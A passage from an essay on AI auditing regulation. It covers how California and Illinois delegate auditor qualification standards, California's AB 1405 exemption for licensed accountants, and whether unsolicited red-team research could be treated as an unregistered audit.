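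Legislators have mostly left others to write the standards. Illinois refers to standards that don't yet exist, and California has given the job to working groups of interested parties. Developers, accounting firms, evaluators and sellers of exams can all afford to send someone to meetings, and each is likely to define competence as what its own people already know. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed already favoured their own organisations. A social worker who has seen what a companion chatbot does to teenagers has knowledge that would belong in some qualifications, but probably has no employer who would pay for them to attend.

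AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This is defensible because accountants already have enforceable rules, and duplicating them would be wasteful. But it also means that part of the new occupation will answer to the accounting profession, whose members know how to examine a company's controls but have no particular training in how models fail.

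A legislature could limit the damage from a badly written qualification by requiring it only of the auditors who certify that a developer has complied with the law. Anyone could still test models, publish the results and send them to the licensed auditor, who would have to explain in the report how they handled those results. An unlicensed linguist's findings could then still influence the official judgement.

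It is unclear whether California's definition of a covered audit includes unsolicited research by outsiders. Xinhua reports that the term means an assessment of the "internal controls, processes or systems" needed to comply with state law. An ordinary red-team test of a chatbot doesn't seem to qualify. But if a university researcher showed, without being asked, that a developer's safeguards don't work as the developer promised in its legally required framework, the developer's lawyer could argue that this was an unregistered audit. The agency has until 2029 to rule out that interpretation by regulation.
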